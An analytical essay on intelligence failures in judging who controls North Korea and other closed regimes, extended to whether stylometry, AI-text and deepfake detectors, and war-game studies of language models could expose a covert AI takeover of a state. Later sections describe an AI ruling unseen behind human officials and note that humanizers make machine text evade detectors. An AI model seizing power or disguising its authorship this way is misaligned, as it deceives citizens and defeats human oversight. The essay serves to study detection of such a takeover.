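An American intelligence official called talk of a failure "simply wrong", because the agencies had known about the enrichment work for years (The Washington Times (2010)). That is partly fair, since the CIA told Congress in November 2002 that the North was building an enrichment plant that could be fully operational by the middle of the decade. But the CIA was wrong about the date and never identified the plant. The National Interest's *U.S. Failures in North Korea* says that satellites had shown a suspect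 building at Yongbyon but not its purpose.

In February 2011 the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that North Korea probably had other enrichment sites (Crail 2011, *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*). He inferred this from how advanced the first plant was.

Analysts have also reported a secret nuclear plant that did not exist. In 1998 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the plutonium works at Yongbyon. The following May, North Korea admitted American inspectors in return for food aid. They found no reactor, and concluded that the site was unsuitable for one. The agency's director had told Congress four years earlier that the North would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Froscher thinks this conviction probably contributed to the mistake, because people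 who are sure that something is hidden are likely to think they have found it.

### A regent who could be arrested

When Kim Jong Il died, some American officials speculated that his son Kim Jong Un, then in his twenties, would be a figurehead for older men, most likely Kim Jong Il's brother-in-law, Jang Song Thaek. Two years later, people still described Jang as the real power behind the throne, according to South China Morning Post's *North Korean leader Kim Jong-un's uncle purged, two aides executed* (2013).

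In early December 2013 the NIS told a parliamentary committee that Jang had apparently lost all his posts, and that the state had executed two of his aides in mid-November. Many South Koreans and outside experts were sceptical. The World (2013), an American public radio programme, listed the agency's earlier blunders as reasons to doubt the claim. Within two weeks state media announced that a military tribunal had convicted Jang of treason and that he had been executed (MPR News, *Kim Jong Un's uncle, formerly North Korea's No. 2, is executed*, 2013).

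The NIS deserves credit for this, but part of the evidence was public. Aidan Foster-Carter, a British specialist on Korea, told the US government broadcaster VOA (2013) that state media used to report on Jang almost daily but had mentioned him only once in October and hardly at all since.

Jang's arrest is one of the few events in the record that bear directly on who had real control. If he had been a regent who could countermand the young ruler's orders, he would presumably have blocked his own arrest, so his fall counts heavily against the theory that he governed through his nephew. It is weaker evidence that Kim Jong Un governed alone. Park Hyung-joong, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, guessed at the time that the army had removed Jang because he had taken away its right to trade abroad. If so, outsiders had seen one powerful group defeat another in the ruler's name.

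### Deaths that had not happened

In November 1986 someone transmitted a message that Kim Il Sung was dead, but he lived until July 1994. NK News, a specialist news service, calls the episode perhaps the strangest in North Korean history.

After the failed summit between Kim Jong Un and President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, a South Korean newspaper, citing a single source, reported that the state had executed Kim Hyok Chol, who had led the preparatory talks, and had punished Kim Yong Chol, a former intelligence chief. Reuters picked the story up within minutes, and The New York Times and others followed. Kim Yong Chol then appeared on television at a concert with other senior officials, according to DW's *North Korea*. CNN reported that Kim Hyok Chol was alive but in custody (Power, in *Confusion on 'executed' envoy Kim Hyok-chol highlights mystery of North Korea*). This was a failure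 by newspapers and shouldn't count against the NIS, although readers abroad may not remember who was responsible.

On 15 April 2020, Kim Jong Un missed the celebration of his grandfather's birthday for the first time since he took power (WTOP, *Satellite imagery finds likely Kim train amid health rumors*, 2020). Unconfirmed reports said he was in fragile condition after surgery, and some said he was dying. A British lecturer in political communications told VICE News that the only thing outsiders could say for sure was that "something is wrong" (*Kim Jong Un Hasn't Been Seen in a Month*, 2020).

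South Korea's government said publicly it saw nothing unusual in the North, and its intelligence officials believed Kim was outside the capital. Satellite images showed a train, probably his, at a station reserved for his family in Wonsan, on the east coast. The monitoring group 38 North, which published the images, warned that the train's presence did not prove where Kim was or what condition he was in (The Asia Business Daily). In early May, state media showed Kim opening a fertiliser factory.

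His reappearance doesn't rule out an illness in April, but it showed that he had not been dying. Seoul's denial was more accurate than the reports it denied, even though the government had an obvious interest in calming the public and had recently been slow to learn of major events in the North. Unlike in 2011, Seoul was reporting that it had seen no signs of alarm over several weeks. A dying ruler would probably have needed doctors, perhaps foreign ones, and the stroke had shown that the NIS could notice that.

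### Sorting the record

The table groups these cases, and a few others, by the type of fact that outsiders were trying to establish.

| Type of fact | What outsiders got right | What they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and weapons | The Yongbyon reactor's potential (1984); the general direction of the missile programme (from 2000) | A reactor the North helped build in Syria (until 2007); the enrichment plant (2010); Kumchang-ri (1998); the speed of missile development (2017) |
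| Movements | Preparations for missile and nuclear tests; Kim Jong Un's probable stay outside Pyongyang (2020) | Which member of the Kim family was visiting China (May 2011) |
| Health and death | Kim Jong Il's stroke (2008); Seoul's denial of a crisis (2020) | Kim Jong Il's supposed surgery (2008); his death (2011) |
| Who decides | Jang's removal (2013) | Jang's supposed regency (2011–13) |
| Intentions | The judgement that the North wanted nuclear weapons (from late 1991) | The peaceful reading of Yongbyon (1980s); two attacks on the South (2010); a prediction that the North would soon return to talks (2009) |

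A success rate calculated from this table would be meaningless, because agencies keep many of their successes secret while legislators and journalists publicise the failures. But the type of error does differ from row to row.

The agencies usually foresaw which weapons North Korea would develop but misjudged when. In early 2017 they told the new Trump administration that the North was at least four years from a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. Within months, North Korean tests had demonstrated enough range to reach Washington (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. intelligence failed to foresee North Korea's nuclear strides*, a reprint from The New York Times). A spokesman for the intelligence agencies denied that they had failed to foresee the tests. His position was defensible on the broad trend, since a published estimate had predicted in 2000 that the North would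 most likely have such a missile by 2015.

Foreign intelligence can detect North Korea's military preparations, but often not their timing. The National Interest notes that the United States detected preparations for the North's nuclear tests in advance. According to the Star-Advertiser, the first test, in 2006, still surprised Washington, which got about an hour's warning from China. The ruler's movements are harder to follow. In May 2011 South Korean officials said that the heir, Kim Jong Un, was travelling in China, where South Korea's National Intelligence Service had agents. The traveller was his father, Kim Jong Il, who was then the ruler.

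Intentions are even harder to determine. Froscher borrows a distinction from Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, between puzzles, which the right information would solve, and mysteries, which no available information can settle. How much the Yongbyon reactor could produce was a puzzle, but the North's reason for building it was a mystery.

In the late 1980s analysts often took signs of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, as evidence that the North wanted a bomb. But the casing of this reactor's fuel corrodes in storage ponds, so even a purely civilian operator would have had to reprocess it, and the plant was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Around December 1991, American analysts began to assume that the North had a weapons programme. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in the declassified documents to explain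 the change, and suspects that wider assumptions about the North had shifted. The North tested a bomb in 2006, so the later judgement was correct, but luck may have played a part.

The question of who decides has an answer at any moment, because some people could get an order reversed and others couldn't. It is therefore not quite a mystery in Treverton's sense, but it resembles one in practice because the answer depends on what would happen if somebody tried. The table's row on this question is short mainly because outsiders almost never learn the answer. Hecker could walk into the building and Roux could examine the patient, but nobody can make an equivalent visit to find out whom the generals would obey. Jang's arrest came as close as anything has to showing this.

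Claims about who will succeed a ruler are somewhat easier to check, because the ruler eventually dies and somebody takes the title, though this can take years. In April 2009 a senior South Korean defence official told American diplomats that Kim Jong Il was obsessed with an orderly succession, but the official did not claim to know who was next. According to The National Interest, there had by then been clear signs for more than three months that Kim had chosen his youngest son. Correctly forecasting the heir would still not have revealed whether he would have real control or be a figurehead, as the speculation about Jang showed.

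### Why the errors recur

Donald Gregg, a former CIA station chief and American ambassador in Seoul, called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in the history of American espionage. He was referring to recruiting human sources. According to Hong Joon-pyo, a leading South Korean politician, the South's network inside the North collapsed in 1998, when the North exposed an agent and purged all his informants.

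The NIS succeeded in 2008 because the sources who found out about the stroke were largely people outside North Korea or visitors to it. It could learn what had passed through Beijing or Dandong, but it had much less chance of learning what stayed inside the leader's compound.

The North also offers little to intercept. It had so few computer networks that The New York Times doubted whether the US National Security Agency had gained anything useful by penetrating them. Its weapons scientists rarely go abroad, so foreign services almost never recruit them. The North also seems to have worked out the patterns of some American satellites. Washington caused some of the gaps itself, because it often diverted satellite coverage to protect its troops in the Middle East.

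South Korea interviews thousands of defectors in some years. They can describe prices, schools and army rations, and the 2011 broadcast showed that they can interpret the state's habits better than officials do. But few of them have met the leadership, and what those few know about it becomes more outdated the longer they are away.

The demand for dramatic news then distorts the information that gets out. Suppose 100 North Korean officials fall from favour and the state executes 10 of them (these numbers are invented). A well-placed source who judges correctly 80% of the time whether each official was executed will report 8 of the 10 real executions and another 18 that never took place. If newspapers print the executions and ignore the demotions, about 69% of their stories (18 of 26) will be false, even though the source is usually right.

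The National Interest argues that the American process for producing intelligence estimates rewards analysts for predicting a bad outcome too early rather than too late, and blames this for the error over Kumchang-ri and the premature date for the enrichment plant. It also accuses South Korean officials of repeatedly telling diplomats that the North was close to collapse, even though the South's own figures showed the North's economy and trade well above their level a decade earlier. Such predictions are hard to disprove, because officials can say that the collapse has only been delayed.

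An AI takeover would be a more sensational story than any execution. If exiles or newspapers reported a takeover, the invented example suggests that most such reports would be false, even with fairly good sources. But a true report might meet the same scepticism as the report about Jang.

### A change that leaves the buildings alone

In August 2008, at about the time Roux found Kim Jong Il in a coma, North Korea changed its nuclear policy. It had been disabling its Yongbyon reactor under an agreement with the United States and four other countries, reportedly on Kim's instructions and against the army's wishes. It now announced that it had stopped disabling the reactor, and on 26 August it said it would consider restoring the site at the request of "relevant institutions" (PBS NewsHour's *South Korean Intelligence Reports Kim Jong Il Recovering from Surgery* (2008)).

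The generals may have taken advantage of their leader's illness. Kim may have approved the change before his stroke, since Pyongyang also had a dispute with Washington over how to verify the agreement. Or the people around him may have done what they thought he wanted. US State Department spokesman Sean McCormack conceded that Washington didn't have a good picture of how the regime made decisions, but said that "we can see very clearly outputs or lack of outputs".

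For some days the ruler could not have given or reversed any order. American satellites and South Korean agents were watching the country closely, and the NIS knew by then that he was ill, but nobody outside could establish who had made one of the state's most important decisions of the year.

A transfer of power to an AI might leave even fewer traces. Foreign doctors revealed Kim Jong Il's stroke, but a change in who commands the army would not involve them. Jang's disappearance from state media pointed to his fall, but the ministers and generals under an AI might all keep their posts and continue to appear on television. The state announced Kim's death in 2011 because it had an heir to install, and it might have no such reason to announce a transfer to an AI. Without new construction or troop movements, foreign services could detect the change only if they knew who was making decisions,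 which they have seldom known in North Korea.

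## Whether texts, voices and video show who is speaking

Foreign analysts rarely learn who made a decision in a closed autocracy, but they can collect the decrees, holiday greetings and broadcasts that follow it. They can then test whether the ruler wrote the words, whether a machine did, and whether the voice and face are his. These tests work much better on some material than on others, and a state that publishes only what it chooses tends to release material that is hard to test.

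### Comparing a text with a person's known writing

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of style. To test whether the ruler wrote a decree, an analyst collects texts that he certainly wrote and texts by other people who might have drafted it. She then counts features that writers find hard to control, usually function words such as "the", "of" and "but", whose frequency depends little on the topic.

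A standard measure, Burrows' Delta, originally used the 150 most frequent words, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012). The analyst converts each word's frequency into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of a candidate's known writing A, over m words:

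Δ(Q, A) = (|z₁(Q) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₘ(Q) − zₘ(A)|) / m

Suppose she compares only three words. The decree scores 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, and the ruler's known writing scores 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5. The gaps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.3, so his Delta is 0.3. If his secretary's Delta is 0.9, the ruler is more likely than the secretary to have written the decree. But some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if the real author is not on the list. If a machine drafted the decree and she did not include one as a candidate, the ruler or the secretary would still have the lowest Delta.

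She therefore needs an error rate, which she gets by running the method on other documents whose authors she knows, ideally of the same type and length, and counting how often it picks the wrong person. A probability calculated from Delta can't replace that error rate. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), a study of the New Testament, turns Delta scores into probabilities with a formula that contains a constant, which the researchers set at 20. If the ruler's Delta were 0.80 and the secretary's 0.90, that formula would give the ruler an 88% chance of being the author. With a constant of 5, it would give him 62%.

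Stylometry can distinguish between staff who write in an official's name. In *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, Iakovlev and Littvay (2026) examined 886 reports that Hungary's ombudsman issued in his name, each of which also recorded the staff member who drafted it. They counted the three-character sequences in each report and plotted reports with similar counts close together. Reports by several of the most prolific drafters formed clear clusters, while those by others were scattered.

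The results were stronger for 1,109 reports by legal analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Iakovlev and Littvay scored the clusters from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter, better separated groups. Grouping the reports of the eight most prolific analysts by author scored 0.41, while grouping them by topic scored −0.31, so the clusters mostly reflected style rather than subject. These scores do not measure how often the method would name the wrong author.

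The method worked much less well on speeches. It separated 14 speeches that Donald Trump gave with a teleprompter from nine that he improvised, but it could not tell his speechwriters apart. It found no stable groups in 466 speeches that Viktor Orbán gave as Hungary's prime minister. Iakovlev and Littvay blame heavy editing, spoken delivery and the structure of Hungarian, though the ombudsman's reports show that Hungarian alone is not an obstacle.

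Several people have usually worked on a closed autocracy's official prose, and much of it repeats fixed titles and slogans. In the New Testament study, passages that the gospels share clearly affected the Delta scores. Stock phrases could similarly make two officials look like one author. A translator chooses the function words of the English version, so the analyst has to work in the original language. Even the original may not help if the ruler's office has always translated or rewritten his drafts.

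Speechwriters also write some of the texts that are supposed to be the ruler's own. If aides had been drafting Mullah Omar's messages since well before he died, the style might not have changed at his death. Style can also change for mundane reasons. Reports by some of the congressional analysts fell into two or more clusters, apparently because those analysts had written in different formats. Anyone who saw the style of a ruler's decrees change abruptly would need to check whether his office had adopted a new template.

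### Judging one document or a whole archive

A machine-text detector can work on a single document. Some detectors measure how predictable its wording is to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are trained on labelled examples of both. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

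The alternative is to estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written without identifying which documents are. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a new archive, about a tenth of them are probably machine-written, because 1.4 is a tenth of the way from 1 to 5. Counting many different words makes the estimate much steadier.

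Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word frequencies to estimate how much of the text in 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from United Nations country teams was written with help from a language model. They took the human word frequencies from documents written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For the machine frequencies, they had a language model reduce real documents to outlines and expand them again.

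By September 2024, language models had written or substantially modified an estimated 23.8% of the text on Newswire, a press release distributor, and 16.5% on the larger PR Newswire. For UN text, the estimate rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. These figures include human drafts that a model reworked.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, and it consistently overestimated the share of machine text. It estimated 2.5% for a set of UN releases with no machine text, and 13.1% when the true share was 10%. Adjusting for this would lower the 13.7% figure to between 10% and 11%. But they call their results a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that people have edited heavily or that imitates human writing well.

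Estimating the share of text written with AI suits a closed autocracy better than judging single documents, because state media usually have an archive from before 2022 that can serve as the human baseline. The analyst would also need samples from a model like the one the state uses. Estimates for the corporate releases showed similar trends with samples from three different OpenAI models, which is mildly encouraging, but a state might use a model that foreigners have never seen. Liang and colleagues also studied only English.

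### Edited and disguised text

Recent tests give little reason to trust an AI detector's verdict on a single document. Companies claim false alarm rates below 1%, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 9% to 15% of recent original scientific abstracts. Some of those may have involved AI, but there is no such doubt about abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate ChatGPT. After an AI had lightly edited these older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

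The same study put machine rewrites through "humanizers", programs that reword machine text to make it look human. The detectors then caught fewer than 4% of the rewrites. A ministry that uses software to correct its grammar could therefore look more suspicious than an AI that writes every decree and runs it through a humanizer.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on human text and on rewrites by current models. Only one had an AUC above 0.8. The paper also warns that rewording can change a number or drop a name while keeping the general meaning. Such errors would matter more in a decree on grain prices than in a birthday greeting, so disguising text this way carries some risk, but an AI could check the figures afterwards.

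Detectors also have trouble distinguishing text that AI edited from text that it wrote. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concerns rules that let scientists polish their reviews with AI but not have it write them. As the title indicates, detectors cannot yet support such rules. An analyst trying to tell whether a ruler dictated a decree and had AI polish it, or had AI write it, would face the same difficulty and would not have the ruler's draft.

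Some detection methods work less well in languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested detectors in 18 languages and found that two well-known ones, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, largely failed outside English, especially in Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic scripts. The paper's explanation is that the underlying models break these scripts into smaller fragments, which makes their estimates of predictability unstable. It also promotes a rival detector that did much better, so its comparisons deserve some caution.

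*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Researchers trained a model to recognise authors' styles across languages, then used it to detect machine-generated text in 11 languages, six of which were missing from its training data. The model ranked first in five languages and second in another five. The 11 did not include Korean or Persian, so analysts of North Korea or Iran would have to measure the error rate themselves.

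### Synthetic voices and faces

Detectors of synthetic recordings look for traces left by the generating software, or for mismatches between the sound and the picture. They can be almost perfect in the laboratory. *AuViRe* (2025), which presents a detector that uses both sound and picture, reports an AUC of 0.9994 on a standard set of videos, but 0.755 on videos from social media. At 0.755, if one genuine and one fake video were picked at random, the detector would rate the genuine one as more suspicious about a quarter of the time.

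Other detectors show the same drop. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that were circulating in 2024, in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes. Human forensic analysts were more accurate, so a foreign intelligence service should not rely on software alone.

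The fakes in that collection are now about two years old, and detectors become outdated quickly. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic and government detectors on real political deepfakes and found that detectors only a few years old were largely obsolete. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reports that detectors keep scoring higher on the standard tests without improving as much on fakes in circulation.

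Ordinary processing of a recording can also hide the traces. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on a set they built of more than 500,000 fake images, and fewer than half had an AUC above 0.6. Simple JPEG compression could make the detectors significantly worse. In *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), 10 out of 12 detectors designed for single images did worse on video frames than on still images, and the score of one fell from 0.92 to 0.55. A state broadcaster chooses how heavily to compress a film before releasing it, and it may compress a genuine film as heavily as a fake.

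Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a detector flags 70% of fake addresses and 30% of genuine ones, and that an analyst initially sees a 10% chance that the ruler's new address is fake. A flag would raise that chance to about 21% and a clean result would lower it to about 5%, so neither would settle much. A clean result also would not show whether the recording is recent, as with the archive film of Khamenei.

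### Ali Bongo's New Year address

In Gabon, a video meant to show that President Ali Bongo was well led some of his critics and rivals to claim that it was a deepfake. Bongo had suffered a stroke in October 2018 and was still receiving treatment abroad at the end of the year. On 31 December, Gabonese television showed him giving his usual New Year address in a two-minute video. He looked stiff, rarely blinked and spoke in an unfamiliar rhythm, according to ADF Magazine (2023).

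A week later, soldiers announced on state radio that they were taking over. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, as DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reports. The coup failed within hours. The presidency announced that its forces had arrested Obiang and killed two of his men.

The video of Bongo was probably genuine. Experts consulted in March 2019 said the tools of the time could not establish with certainty whether it was a deepfake, according to *Gabon*, by the digital rights group Internet Without Borders. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) says forensic analysis never found any manipulation, and argues that the mere idea of deepfakes was enough to destabilise the country further. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes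 Bongo's odd appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

Whether or not the video was fake, the suspicion hurt Bongo's government by taking away the ordinary way of reassuring people that he was alive. It is less clear how much the suspicion influenced the soldiers. Internet Without Borders quotes their complaint that others were putting on display "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They seem to have objected to the use of a sick man rather than to a fake video, so a video that everyone accepted as real might have provoked them just as much.

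Later testimony suggests that Bongo's family may have governed in his place. According to Newsday, witnesses described his son, Noureddin, as the main person giving orders at the presidential palace after Bongo's stroke. The army overthrew Bongo in August 2023, and in November 2025 a court sentenced Noureddin and Bongo's wife, Sylvia, to 20 years in prison in their absence. Africanews (2025) reports that Sylvia's convictions included incitement to forgery and Noureddin's included theft of titles and positions.

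The trial took place under the government that replaced Bongo's, which had an interest in discrediting the family. Noureddin called the verdict predetermined. Sylvia also denies taking any part in government. In *Sylvia Bongo accuse*, an article about an interview she gave in London, she challenges her critics to produce one official document that she signed for her husband. The lack of one would be weak evidence in her favour, since anyone ruling in Bongo's name would have wanted his signature on the papers.

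If the witnesses are right, an analyst in January 2019 could have correctly judged the video authentic and still been wrong about who was running Gabon.

### Who wrote it, who approved it and who decides

An analyst who has good evidence that a machine drafted a decree closing the northern border would still need separate evidence to conclude that the ruler never approved it, and further evidence to conclude that a machine made the decision.

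Rulers routinely approve words they didn't write. Hungary's ombudsman signed hundreds of reports his staff had drafted, and this was no sign that he had lost control of his office. If software replaced the staff, he could still refuse to sign. A ruler might also approve a decree without reading it. That approval would be real, but it would be weak evidence of whose policy it was.

Even proof that the ruler had not approved the decree would not show that an AI had made the decision. His generals might have agreed on the closure and had a clerk write the text with a chatbot.

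How strongly machine drafting suggests AI control depends mainly on how often human governments draft by machine. Suppose an AI in control would write 95% of decrees itself, and the analyst starts with a 1.5% probability of AI control, as in the earlier worked example. The table shows how much one machine-drafted decree should change that probability. The last column assumes she has only a flag from a detector that catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. All these numbers are invented.

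| Share of decrees that human officials draft by machine | Likelihood ratio if she is certain a machine drafted it | Probability of AI control if she is certain | Probability of AI control after a detector's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Finding that a machine drafted a decree is fairly strong evidence of AI control when machine drafting is rare, but almost worthless once officials do it routinely. At that point, even a perfect detector would be no better than a poor one. More decrees from the same office wouldn't help much either, because the evidence they provide overlaps. The estimated share of machine-drafted text in UN press releases more than tripled within two quarters of 2023, which suggests that cautious institutions adopt the practice quickly.

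An AI could decide what the government announces and leave the drafting to clerks, so statements written by people are no reassurance. Evidence that a machine wrote them also doesn't change the odds that the AI, rather than its operators, is in control, as in the earlier worked example.

Style is more useful for telling whether one known person has replaced another. If analysts had long samples that the ruler and his deputy had each written themselves, a shift towards the deputy's habits would suggest that a human circle was ruling rather than the ruler himself.

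Improvised speech might also help show who is speaking. Iakovlev and Littvay found that the more Trump departed from his prepared text, the more closely the speech resembled his improvised ones. A ruler who put down his script before a live audience and answered an unexpected question would give good evidence that he was alive and lucid, though not that anyone would obey him.

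## Experiments comparing human and machine decisions

A state's choices might reveal that an AI makes them even if people write all its decrees. If AI systems handled confrontations differently from human leaders, an analyst with a long enough record of confrontations could tell whether an AI or a person was in charge. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises since 2024, sometimes alongside people. The models differ from people but also from one another, and a sentence or two of instructions can change how a model behaves.

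### The first war games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models given the same war game. In the game, Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the US president. In the second move, an American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. Each model simulated a whole team's discussion and then its choices.

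The study compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could easily have missed small differences, so these counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts.

Where the models differed from the experts, they were more aggressive in some choices and less in others. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Such agreement might be a useful sign that a machine is making the decisions, but a foreign analyst would need the minutes of the meeting to see it.

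In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with no human players. The models chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attacks. Over ten games that began without a conflict, the average score was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Llama-2-Chat. All the models escalated at first, and in some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

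Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models. But the gap in escalation between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 was more than fourfold, so an analyst would have needed to know which model was in use to predict how much it would escalate. Training also affected the results, since a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and the released version never did.

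### What newer models do

These models are now obsolete, but their successors have not been reliably peaceful. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender, scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

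The three models had recognisable styles. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini's only 50%. Claude mostly did what it had announced when little was at stake, but at moderate levels of escalation 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak of escalation was 175, roughly nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline, and 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack, in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint on the same turn that GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint. A foreign analyst who had watched GPT-5.2 through several slow disputes could also wrongly expect its restraint to continue.

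Payne's games had no human players, so they show how three models differ from one another but not how the models differ from human leaders. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, though these were groups of students on American MBA programmes rather than experts. The students had played four crisis simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then received the same briefings and menus of actions.

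In the first round, which had 63 decisions, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, which had 45, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision offered three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. In the second round, then, the students' choices barely helped predict the models'.

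This doesn't mean that the models were behaving like machines. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the six models was 0.41, and adding the students lowered it only to 0.39. The number of decisions also suggests that one group of students played each country or organisation. If so, we can't tell how often two groups of students would have agreed, and they might have differed just as much.

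Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data, again without human players. They put 151 nuclear dilemmas to eight models, varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and received about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly, but no pair did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. A model's style may therefore show in only some kinds of decision.

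### Can a prompt remove a model's style?

Some of the best evidence for lasting styles comes from a much simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When the game is repeated, players can punish or forgive earlier moves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments between language models and standard strategies, and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by the models.

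They describe the models' habits as "strategic fingerprints". Anthropic's model cooperated again 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's and 9% for Google's. Payne sees striking parallels between these habits and the styles in his later nuclear games, although those games used a newer generation of models. However, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varies across generations as well as providers. A state's conduct might therefore change because its technicians installed a model update, with no change in who was in control.

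Instructions can alter a model's choices just as much. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, when they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think about de-escalation first. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48%. They ran only ten simulations of each version, and larger models might be affected more or less.

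The language of the instructions can change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country at the end of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate, and ran each version 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was winning, the figures were 40% and 0%.

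The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a separate test on the winning position, Touchent told the model which language to think in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time if it reasoned in English and 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. An analyst who tested a copy of a foreign state's model in her own language might therefore badly misjudge how it behaves in that state.

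Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition and every language. Their behaviour was stable but would not help anyone tell them apart.

Instructing models to play a certain kind of character has had mixed effects. Lamparth and colleagues described whole teams to the models as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" and found no significant difference in the models' choices. But in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), selfish or cooperative personalities did shape how newer models played repeated games. Pairs of selfish players running on Mistral Large always defected in one of the games, whatever form of communication the researchers allowed. The older result therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI couldn't play the part of a particular ruler.

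### How many crises would an analyst need?

Suppose an analyst knows that the missing ruler escalates 40% of crises, and that an AI in his place would escalate 60%. (The figures are invented.) Over the next ten crises, the state escalates seven times. The likelihood ratio of AI control against the ruler is:

L = (0.6⁷ × 0.4³) / (0.4⁷ × 0.6³) = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

Each escalation multiplies the odds of AI control by 1.5, and each crisis without one divides them by 1.5. The result therefore depends only on the number of escalations minus the number of crises without one, which here is four. If the ruler and the AI were the only possibilities and the analyst started with a 1.5% probability of AI control, she would now put it at about 7%. The ruler would escalate seven or more crises out of ten about 5% of the time.

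To get from 1.5% to more than 50%, she would need to see 11 more escalations than non-escalations. If an AI was in charge and escalated 60% of crises, this would take about 55 crises on average.

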